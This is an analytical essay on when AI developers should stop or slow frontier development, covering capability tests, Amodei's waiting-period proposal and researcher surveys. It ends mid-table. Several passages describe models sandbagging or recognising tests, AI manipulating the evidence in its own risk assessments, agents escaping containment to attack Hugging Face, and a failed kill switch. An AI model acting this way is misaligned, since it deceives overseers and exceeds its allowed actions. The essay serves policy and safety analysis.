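A promise to stop depends on tests that can show a model is still safely below the line. If a model fails tasks much easier than building a weapon, testers can infer that it can't build one. Once it passes all the easier tasks, as Claude Opus 4.6 nearly did with METR's, those tasks no longer set an upper bound on its abilities.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached an earlier version of its automated research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It asked 16 of its researchers whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague, and they said no. Such surveys are a poor substitute for a test. METR found that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small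 sample and how it framed the questions.

Harder tests would help, but they are slow and expensive to make. A tester who timed two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would have to pay for 3,200 hours of work, and new models might already be able to do the tasks by the time the test was ready.

When a company's tests can no longer show whether a model has a dangerous ability, what the company must do depends on how it worded its promise. If it promised to stop once someone demonstrates the ability, it may continue, but if it promised to stop unless it can rule the ability out, it must stop, even though the model may be harmless. Anthropic avoided this choice with Opus 4.6. It judged that the model was below the threshold but still published a report on the risk of sabotage, much as it would have had to do if the model had been above it. It is far easier for a company to write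 a report than to halt on the same evidence.

### How hard the testers try

Test results also depend on how much effort the testers make. Suppose a model produces a working cyberattack once in every 100 attempts. Testers who try 50 times have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of at least one. Better tools or instructions can also reveal abilities that a simple test misses. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

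Companies don't always test their models' abilities as thoroughly as they should. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

The usual remedy is a safety margin, so that a company acts before its tests show the dangerous ability. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold margin in effective training compute, a measure that counts better methods as well as more computing. The company dropped the number in 2024 because nobody could predict confidently how large the margin should be. Google DeepMind still sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels. It may move them if it judges that a model is still far from danger, so a promise to stop depends on that judgement.

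Automated AI research is partly an exception. Google DeepMind doesn't expect outsiders to try harder than it does to speed up AI research with its models, so it can learn a good deal from its own progress. But the company gets this evidence only after it has started using the model for that research, which is too late for a rule meant to prevent such use.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects that it is being tested might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI lists sandbagging as a research area and plans to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's abilities if it can't work around the problem. That bound is hard to estimate once a model passes most of the available tests, and harder still if the model may be failing the others on purpose.

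If a model can recognise tests and hide its abilities, that undermines a promise to stop more than poor testing does. More effort can correct an honest underestimate, but such a model may recognise the better tests too. A company could then go past the line while keeping its promise in good faith. The risk grows with ability, so tests are least reliable for the models that most need them. Anthropic expects that at the automated research threshold, AI may do much of the research behind its own risk assessments. It recommends that developers then consider whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence.

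### Why test for abilities at all?

Defenders of capability thresholds argue that they measure danger more directly than computing power or prediction error does. A regulator worried about biological weapons can have experts test whether a model helps a novice make one, which can't be determined from the model's training compute or prediction error. A test for a particular danger also indicates what to do about it, which a compute threshold does not. After its findings about Opus 4, for example, Anthropic could block dangerous biology and leave the rest of the model available.

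This is a strong argument for using capability tests to choose safeguards, but a weaker one for relying on them alone to decide when to stop, because the tests cover only the dangers someone has thought to list. The companies' lists also differ. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main framework in 2025, while Google DeepMind has a critical level for harmful manipulation. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattack, the danger that led OpenAI to hold back its largest training run.

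This defence also works least well for the acceleration threshold. Faster AI research doesn't hurt anyone directly. Anthropic included the threshold because faster research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner than people can prepare for it. The threshold measures the speed of progress, so a company could meet it with a model that passes every safety test for weapons and cyberattacks.

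## Is a limit on speed a better answer than a stopping point?

If the worry is how fast AI improves, a law could limit the speed and leave open how capable AI may become. In the dam example, the water would be allowed to rise only so many centimetres a day, whatever its level. Lawmakers could set such a limit without knowing where the danger begins, which none of the proposed stopping rules identifies well.

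Amodei proposed such a limit in his essay of 30 November 2026. It is one of five principles for a law on companies at or near the frontier:

1. Risk assessment. A company would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security each time it began to train the model or use it internally. It would also disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
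3. Embedded evaluators. Every company would have to let these inspectors in.
4. A speed limit. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successor.
5. Pacing the frontier. Companies could not train or deploy models that crossed set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei's principle of "pacing the frontier" is itself a stopping rule. He therefore wants stopping points as well as a speed limit, though he gives no values for the stopping points.

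### Waiting 60 to 90 days

AI already helps to build AI, so a ban on recursive self-improvement would have to specify how much help is too much. Amodei describes a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data. Full recursive self-improvement, in which no human takes part, is at the other end. He thinks that AI can't do this yet but may soon be able to, and that any company would be unwise to allow it.

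He would draw a line between these extremes with a waiting period, in a passage quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. This would give people time to test the new model and find its faults before anyone used it to develop the next one.

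The wait restricts only one use of the model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is trying a shorter wait, during which it can use the model for security, alignment and safety work once it has cleared the model for internal use. The exemption makes sense because the wait is meant to let safety work catch up, and the newest model may be the best tool for that work.

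Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each split causes more than one further split on average, the reaction grows. Control rods absorb neutrons, so operators push them further in to lower that average.

A control rod reduces how much each step adds to the next, whereas a waiting period lengthens the time between steps. A waiting period is closer to a reactor's delayed neutrons, the fewer than 1 per cent that emerge seconds after an atom splits rather than almost instantly. Without them, the reaction could grow too fast for anyone to move the rods. A waiting period similarly gives people time to use their other controls, but it does not replace them.

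### How a wait slows the loop

Suppose each generation of models takes 120 days to build, and that work on it can't start until the previous generation is available to help. A 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to 210 days. If automation then cuts the work to 20 days, the cycle still takes at least 110 days.

| Work on each generation | Generations a year without a wait | Cycle with a 90-day wait | Generations a year with the wait |
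|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 210 days | 1.7 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 150 days | 2.4 |
| 20 days | 18.3 | 110 days | 3.3 |
| 5 days | 73 | 95 days | 3.8 |

The wait cuts the number of generations by 43 per cent when the work on each takes 120 days, and by 82 per cent when it takes 20. It has the largest effect when the loop is fastest, which is when people would have the least time to react. Even if the work took no time, the wait would limit the loop to about four generations a year.

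But the wait does not limit how much each generation improves. Over four generations, ability would roughly double if each model were 20 per cent better than the last, and would increase ten-thousandfold if each were ten times better.

A wait might encourage larger steps. Five upgrades that each build on the one before would require five 90-day waits, or 450 days in total, while a company that saved the same improvements for one big upgrade would wait only once. Larger steps would weaken Christiano's case for learning from weaker models.

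A regulator could also limit the size of each step. If each generation could be at most 1.5 times as capable as the last, four generations would improve capability at most about fivefold. The regulator would need a way to measure capability, which a waiting period seems not to require because it is measured only in days.

Amodei's version doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because someone has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable. Ten upgrades of 7 per cent each might not count as significant individually, but together they would nearly double a model's ability. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each upgraded model with the last one that had completed a waiting period.

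### Research continues with older models

Laboratories could continue their research during a waiting period with the models they already had. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the resulting delay using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate. In their simulations, 60-day waits delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and 14-day waits by 37 days. The effect was small because the best model already in use was only slightly behind the new one. If all research stopped during each wait, six generations with 60-day waits would add 360 days.

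Having to use older models slows a laboratory more when models are improving quickly. Suppose AI's contribution doubles the speed of research every 120 days. A laboratory limited to models at least 60 days old would then work about 29 per cent more slowly than it could with its newest one. If the doubling took only 30 days, it would work 75 per cent more slowly. Even then, the wait would not bring its research to a standstill.

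Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He describes both figures as highly uncertain. He also makes the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. His results are similar to Gould and Bostock's, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling.

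In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down would allow "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. On Lifland's estimates, the waiting period would provide less than six months. Amodei could reply that an agency might lengthen the wait and that his other principles would add further delays.

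The AI Futures Project sees more promise in capping the computing power that a company may use for AI research. A cap would slow the research whichever model the company used, so the company couldn't avoid the slowdown by switching to an older one. But inspectors would have to distinguish computing used for research from computing used to serve customers.

### What Anthropic has delayed

Anthropic's delay lasts 14 days from the end of training and applies to any model that advances the frontier. Amodei calls it an experiment and says the company may lengthen it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he thinks even a short delay prevents a new model from going straight to work on its successor. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept the rule throughout the period of rapid acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research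 by about two weeks.

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted the delay. The company wants to improve the new model's alignment and protect its weights, the internal numbers a thief would need to run it. According to Mathur, Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of the dozens it had already moved. It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

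Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Lifland's modelling suggests that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both could be right, because Anthropic has delayed one training run while its research continues, and by January it may have better methods to use in that run. The postponement does little to slow AI, but it could considerably improve security, which was one of its stated purposes.

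The financial cost is harder to judge. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models have led to "costly delays". Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the essay, but that is weak evidence that investors saw no cost, because index funds had to buy the stock that day, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

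The same blog points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when the company will be ready. Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, so the decision came well before the essay. The blog accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because false statements to investors carry legal risk.

Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the programs that detect misuse, though the delay doesn't slow its research.

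### What OpenAI has paused

OpenAI's pauses followed incidents. In August, it halted some training for two weeks, and moving work to safer computer systems also caused "significant costs and delays" to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

In September, OpenAI stopped training again after a model got onto the internet. A kill switch had also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume only after adding safeguards. On 28 September, it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

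These pauses gave OpenAI time for repairs but did not limit how fast it could develop AI afterwards. By November, it had an unreleased model that predicted text better than GPT-6.2 Astra. It might have had a stronger one without the pauses, but nobody has published a measurement of how much time it lost.

### Which research counts as safety research?

A company that wants to avoid the waiting period could describe capability research as safety research, often without lying. Work on making a model follow instructions more reliably is alignment research, but it also makes the model a better research assistant. For example, the Claude agents that worked on supervising stronger models were also looking for ways to improve those models' performance.

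Amodei suggests that an embedded evaluator could judge doubtful cases. The evaluator would need a record of every job that used the new model. Tech Trenches objects that nobody has yet promised to keep or publish such a record for Anthropic's 14 days. Access could also be a problem, since Anthropic refused METR some of the data it requested during its assessment.

A law could bar the new model from all research, which would be much easier to check. Safety researchers would then have to study the new model without its help, just when they most needed to make progress. As a compromise, the law could allow only projects that an evaluator had approved in advance. Some capability research would still get through, but the company could no longer decide what counted as safety research.

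### Why 60 days?

Amodei gives no calculation for the 60 or 90 days. Two episodes from 2026 offer a rough guide to how long outsiders and companies need. METR worked on its assessment of Anthropic for 78 days, so a 60-day wait would have ended before it finished. But METR was measuring the pace of research, and checking the safety of one model might take less time. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the Hugging Face break-in, so a 14-day wait would have left almost no time to act on the discovery.

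An arbitrary number does less harm in a speed limit than in a stopping point. If 60 days proves too short, the agency can lengthen the wait before the next model, but if a ceiling on ability is too high, the first sign of the mistake may be a disaster. This advantage holds only if each step is small enough for people to survive the mistake and learn from it.

The wait could instead last until evaluators had finished their tests and were satisfied with the results. That would justify its length, but a company whose model kept failing would have to wait indefinitely, so the speed limit would become a stopping rule.

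### Arriving later

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks the proposed waiting periods would still let AI development move too fast. He says that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically from its present rate, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The same article quotes Sanders as saying that someone racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes rather than ease up on the accelerator.

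In thezvi's post *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. A waiting period suits Eth's aim better than Sanders's because it affects a very fast loop most. But if the cliff is close, even a car at today's speed will soon reach it. Another commenter quoted in the post, who sympathises with pacing, admits he has no idea how to measure a speed limit.

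Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, focus on how people can use a delay to prepare. They were responding to an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies called for tools to pace automated AI development. They write that if AI research became fully automated, jumps as large as the one Claude Mythos brought in cybersecurity might come every week or even every day. Defenders would have less time to prepare for engineered viruses, and companies might lose control of their models. A company could also gain great power from models far ahead of anything the public could use.

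Fist and Khan would prepare for pacing now but impose it only if the risks required it. Regulators would identify which kinds of automated research were too dangerous, then encourage companies to move staff and computing power to other work, such as applying AI in medicine and other fields or building defences, for example by using AI to repair flaws in widely used software. They think that people who doubt AI research will accelerate might accept a limit that takes effect only at a danger threshold, since those people expect never to reach it. Fist and Khan's plan would make better use of the delay than simply waiting, but someone would still have to decide where the danger begins.

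The value of a delay also depends on how long safety work takes. Suppose dangerous AI is 18 months away and a speed limit adds five months. If researchers need 20 months to learn how to control it, the speed limit gives them enough time. If they need three years, they will still be 13 months short.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small by making the right choices, though he gives little argument for this. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but he doesn't explain what evidence would convince it.

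## Why do AI researchers disagree about when to stop?

Other AI researchers disagree about stopping at least as widely as Amodei and Lifland do. Surveys have measured how fast researchers would like AI to advance, and longer interviews give some of their reasons.

### Three surveys on speed

The best-known survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), collected answers in autumn 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey is now mainly of historical interest. As a group, the researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved such a problem about three years after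 the survey.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on when people should build AGI, meaning AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. In October 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had written AI papers, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* gives the results.

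| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make you most optimistic for humanity? | Slower 35%, current speed 27%, faster 38% |
| Field, published 2025 | When should we build AGI? | As fast as possible 23%, soon 28%, eventually but not soon 42%, never 7% |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | How fast should the most powerful models advance? | Slow down nearly 40%, pause temporarily 16%, keep the current pace about 25% |

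The surveys' questions and samples differ too much to establish that researchers are becoming more cautious, though the results seem to point that way. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that a change of speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the common objection that only careful developers would slow down.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of respondents to the Cybernews poll favoured slowing or stopping AI development. With only 103 respondents, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points even if Cybernews had chosen them at random, so the true figure could be below half. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent of Americans think AI is developing too fast.

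In the earlier surveys, only about 15 per cent of the people invited by Grace and colleagues took part, and 10 per cent of those invited by Field. The AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell, who ignored her invitation from Grace and colleagues, suspected such surveys attract junior people and those keen to have their voices heard, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

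The published results don't show which measurement researchers think should trigger a halt, at what value, or what would have to happen before work resumed. Grace and colleagues' survey offered "much slower" as an answer, but not a halt. The results also don't separate people who oppose a slowdown because they think AI is safe from those who think a slowdown would fail.

### How the wording changes the answer

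Grace and colleagues also asked random groups of respondents differently worded questions about the risk of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent when the question was how likely future AI advances were to cause it, and 10 per cent when the question was how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause it. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Scientific American reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most people who answer such surveys analyse the risks carefully.

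For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, rather than to estimate probabilities. About 3 per cent named existential risk and another 4 per cent named alignment and control, while 11 per cent named malicious use and 9 per cent misinformation.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because someone can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. The question measures priorities, so it gives little information about how dangerous respondents think AI is.

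O'Donovan and colleagues also found that researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to worry most about existential risk or alignment, but also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Believing that powerful AI is coming can evidently lead people to opposite conclusions about how fast to develop it.

### Twenty-five researchers on red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers directly about limits in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, mostly from AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

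The interviewer asked whether there were any "red lines" for automated research, meaning limits that, if crossed, should trigger a big response from developers or governments. The participants disagreed about whether to set such limits, and even supporters saw difficulties. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a line is, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to prevent. For example, an inspector can easily check a test score, but a model might reach that score without being able to improve itself.

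A former employee of a leading AI company thought a red line drawn too early would hold back useful work and one drawn too late would be useless when people needed it. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because a simple rule is crude but everyone can see whether a company has followed it. Almost all participants favoured more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits.

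Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company staff said they had repeatedly seen arguments against rapid progress turn out to be wrong. One PhD student said academics who raise the subject risk being derided as crackpots. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies also need to impress investors.

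Researchers could test these explanations by interviewing the same people before and after they changed jobs. If experience inside a company persuades people, sceptics who join one should change their minds. Researchers can also check the participants' views against events. One participant suggested watching for AI that could complete 40-hour tasks, and METR's latest results put the best models at about that level, with a 50 per cent success rate.

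### How likely is a catastrophe?

Individual estimates of the risk cover almost the whole possible range. According to Field, LeCun puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at effectively zero, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99 per cent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio's 2023 estimate of 20 per cent and Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

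The best argument for a low estimate of the risk is that several things have to go wrong. Someone has to build a system far more capable than today's, it has to pursue harmful goals, and people have to fail to stop it. If each of these has a 20 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is below 1 per cent, but if each has an 80 per cent chance, it is about 51 per cent. People who disagree about each step can therefore reach very different estimates.

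Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52 per cent of researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. Alliancy gives a figure of about 70 per cent for superintelligence.

Field found that beliefs about the other two steps tend to go together. Some experts see AI as a tool that has no goals of its own and that people can always switch off. Others expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. Experts who wanted AGI soon leaned towards agreeing that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale. Those who never wanted AGI averaged 1.8.

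Among the experts surveyed, the least worried also knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the prediction that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Learning about safety may make people more worried, but people who aren't worried also have less reason to read about it.

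Researchers who give higher estimates of the risk point out that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considers the risk from present models low, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. But he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent, because Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that people lack clear frameworks for thinking about how self-improvement is likely to turn out. If that is right, low estimates deserve no more confidence than high ones.

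Even people who agree about the risk can disagree about stopping. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger but thought Anthropic was trying its best. Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent may keep building if they believe it would be 25 per cent without their company. According to Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says senior people at the laboratories see themselves as the good side and think stopping would make things worse. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another and should "just slow down".

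Evidence about each step would be more useful than another survey of overall estimates. For instance, regular shutdown drills could test the belief that people can always switch AI off. OpenAI's kill switch failed in September, which counts against that belief. But one failure can't show whether the problem is hard to fix. If shutdown kept working as models became more capable, and the models never tried to prevent it, high estimates should fall.

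### Would the danger arrive gradually?

If danger increases gradually, developers can wait for small accidents and stop when they become too serious, but if it arrives suddenly, developers must stop before there are clear warnings.

One company researcher in the interviews objected to the idea that self-improvement is absent today and will start working one day. He thought it looked much more gradual, and developments since then partly support him. AI's contribution to AI research has grown in steps that METR and the companies could observe, and people still do part of the work. Christiano's case for learning from weaker models also assumes gradual progress.

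But a steady rise in ability can produce a sudden rise in harm. A group of agents that can get into 99 per cent of the systems it needs for an attack may achieve nothing, while a slightly better group may succeed completely. Amodei said the Hugging Face incident caused minimal economic damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

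Another company researcher expected a jump once models could judge their own answers, because people would then no longer hold up progress. Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave the argument for an intelligence explosion roughly even odds of being broadly correct. As Grace and colleagues worded it, the argument was that once machines could outperform people at every task, technological progress might become more than ten times faster in less than five years. But the median estimate of the chance of such explosive progress within two years of that point was 20 per cent.

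Gradual progress can still be too fast for governments. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks that AI can complete grows about tenfold in a year, which is how long a legislature might take to pass a law. In a proposal from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and their co-authors would delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread its development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

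Developers could test the gradual view by predicting, before training each new model, which dangerous abilities it will have and how much damage it could do. If their predictions were usually right, waiting for warning signs would be safer. Repeated surprises would be a reason to stop earlier, even if average test scores kept rising smoothly.

### Would a pause in 2023 have been wasted?

The 2023 open letter called for a pause when the best model was GPT-4. Amodei says a pause made little sense then because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. In his view, trying to solve their alignment problems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

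He argues that today's models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. An extra year or two could therefore greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to improve alignment. The Indian Express lists other uses he has in mind for the extra time, including more testing and research into what happens inside models.

An example supports his view. Suppose models become useful for alignment research 18 months before they become catastrophically dangerous. A six-month pause during that period would give researchers 24 months with useful models. The same pause before that period would leave them with 18, because it would delay both dates by six months.

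Models become informative by gaining the abilities that make them dangerous. Researchers can learn about deception and hacking from today's models because those models can deceive and hack. Developers who wait for informative models therefore have to stop after models become dangerous but before the danger becomes catastrophic. In 2023, nobody knew how long that interval would be, or whether there would be one. Little of it may now remain, by Amodei's own estimate of 6 to 12 months.

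Developers would also have to recognise when to stop, and according to thezvi, Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic would notice that moment and then stop. Someone who wants to continue can always say that researchers would learn more from the next model.

Besides alignment experiments, a pause in 2023 could have given governments time to hire inspectors, write reporting rules and work out how to verify a halt, none of which requires a stronger model. Field and colleagues mention that OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before releasing GPT-4, so developers could find useful safety work even then. But the letter's deadline was only six months away, and governments might well have wasted the time.

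Amodei is probably right that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers much less about controlling powerful agents than a pause today would. But this is a weaker reason for having done nothing else then, because people now have to build the institutions for slowing AI while AI is advancing much faster.

Amodei's argument also supports a longer halt than he wants. If current models offer an almost endless supply of insight, safety researchers have plenty to study without anyone building stronger ones. His case for continuing must then rest on his other reasons, which thezvi lists as the benefits of AI, Amodei's belief that developers can build it safely, and the fear that authoritarian states would build stronger models first. thezvi would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

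Researchers could test how much they need stronger models by applying alignment methods developed on older models to newer ones. If the methods worked nearly as well, an earlier pause would have been more useful than Amodei thinks. The one comparable result so far supports his view, because the supervision methods that Anthropic's Claude agents discovered on smaller models didn't carry over cleanly to full-size ones. Developers could also record how quickly they learn new things from a model they have built. If they learned most of what they could from it within a few months, they would have a better case for building the next one.

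### What a delay would cost

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease a few years before it became curable, and that he himself survived a cancer that could not have been treated fifty years ago. For someone in his father's position, a delay of even a year or two in finding a cure could be fatal.

Many researchers expect large benefits. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 54 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks and 9 per cent thought the reverse, according to Tech Brew (2025).

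A pause could save lives by making extinction less likely, but it would also delay AI that could prevent deaths. Suppose stronger AI would prevent ten million deaths a year and extinction would kill about eight billion people. A one-year delay would then save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. A 14-year delay would have to reduce it by more than about 1.75 points. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay.

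Someone who puts the risk of extinction near zero, as LeCun does, would reject even a short delay because they see almost no risk to reduce. But people who put the risk at 20 per cent could also reject a delay if they expected everyone to waste the time. Most people who take the risk seriously therefore disagree mainly about how much safer a year of delay would make AI.

The calculation also assumes that a halt would delay every cure. Existing models could continue to help with medical research, and some of the remaining delays have nothing to do with intelligence. A PhD student in the interviews pointed out that showing a new drug is effective can take months or years of laboratory work. If that work is the main source of delay, a halt to stronger models would cause fewer deaths than calculated. Governments could check this by recording how often doctors and drug developers use the newest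 models to do something they couldn't do with older ones.

### Does a pause store up a larger jump?

Another objection is that chip factories would keep working during a pause. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year and a law halts training for two years. Without the halt, developers could train a model with twice the computing power after one year and another with four times as much after two. After the halt, they could go straight to four times as much, with no intermediate model to learn from.

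Altman argued in February 2023 that developing AGI sooner would probably make the transition slower, because less unused computing power would have built up. Anyone who believes that people learn to control AI through small steps has reason to take this argument seriously.

The size of the jump in AI capabilities after a pause depends on what companies do with their chips during it. If they couldn't train stronger models, they would probably order fewer chips and use more of the ones they had to serve customers. They could still switch those chips to training when the pause ended, unless the law limited the size of the first training run and raised the limit slowly. Without such a limit, a pause is much more open to the objection that it would lead to a sudden jump.

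Grace and colleagues gathered some indirect evidence by asking researchers how much slower AI would have advanced over the previous decade with only half as much of various inputs. The researchers thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that less research effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. But they considered all the inputs important, and many answered zero or 100 per cent, which made Grace and colleagues suspect that some had misunderstood the question.

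Better evidence would come from a company that stopped training for several months while its stock of chips grew. If its next model improved no more than usual, the objection would look weak. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted only about two weeks each, too short to test the objection.

### One break-in, several explanations

People with opposing views all cite the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. Amodei sees it mainly as a failure of alignment. He compares the agents to a "fanatically devoted collective" and notes that they attacked targets unrelated to their task. He thinks the only reason they didn't cause a catastrophe is that they weren't capable enough. He wants every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it, and he therefore favors pacing.

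Gebru and Bender blame poor security instead. If they are right, OpenAI needed better barriers and closer supervision, and the incident gives little reason to limit how capable AI becomes. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks the hacks of recent months prove that the safety problems are real, whether the cause was uncontrollable technology or negligence.

People who want to stop now can accept both explanations. They might argue that a company that can't contain today's agents shouldn't build stronger ones, whatever caused the failure. That is a good reason to halt until security improves, but justifying a permanent ceiling would also require a reason to think security could never be good enough.

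Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked anyone. The reason could still be fairly ordinary. If their training rewarded them for finding the right answers by any means, they may have treated another company's computers as one more place to look.

OpenAI could repeat the exercise in a sealed copy of the same systems. If a clear instruction or a corrected reward stopped the attacks, the incident would look more like an engineering mistake. If the agents kept attacking, and more capable models did so more often, Amodei's interpretation would be much stronger, and so would the case for halting development until someone found out why.

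## Who could set a stopping point and make it hold?

If OpenAI had halted development until it understood the Hugging Face attack, its rivals could have carried on. Someone therefore has to make several companies, and perhaps several countries, keep to a stopping point. How hard that is depends partly on what each company would do if it were sure the others had stopped.

Suppose there are only two companies, A and B, and each must either stop or race. The table shows what A gets in two cases, and B faces the same choices with the roles reversed. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

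| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff if winning is a prize | A's payoff if winning is dangerous even for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 3 | 4 |
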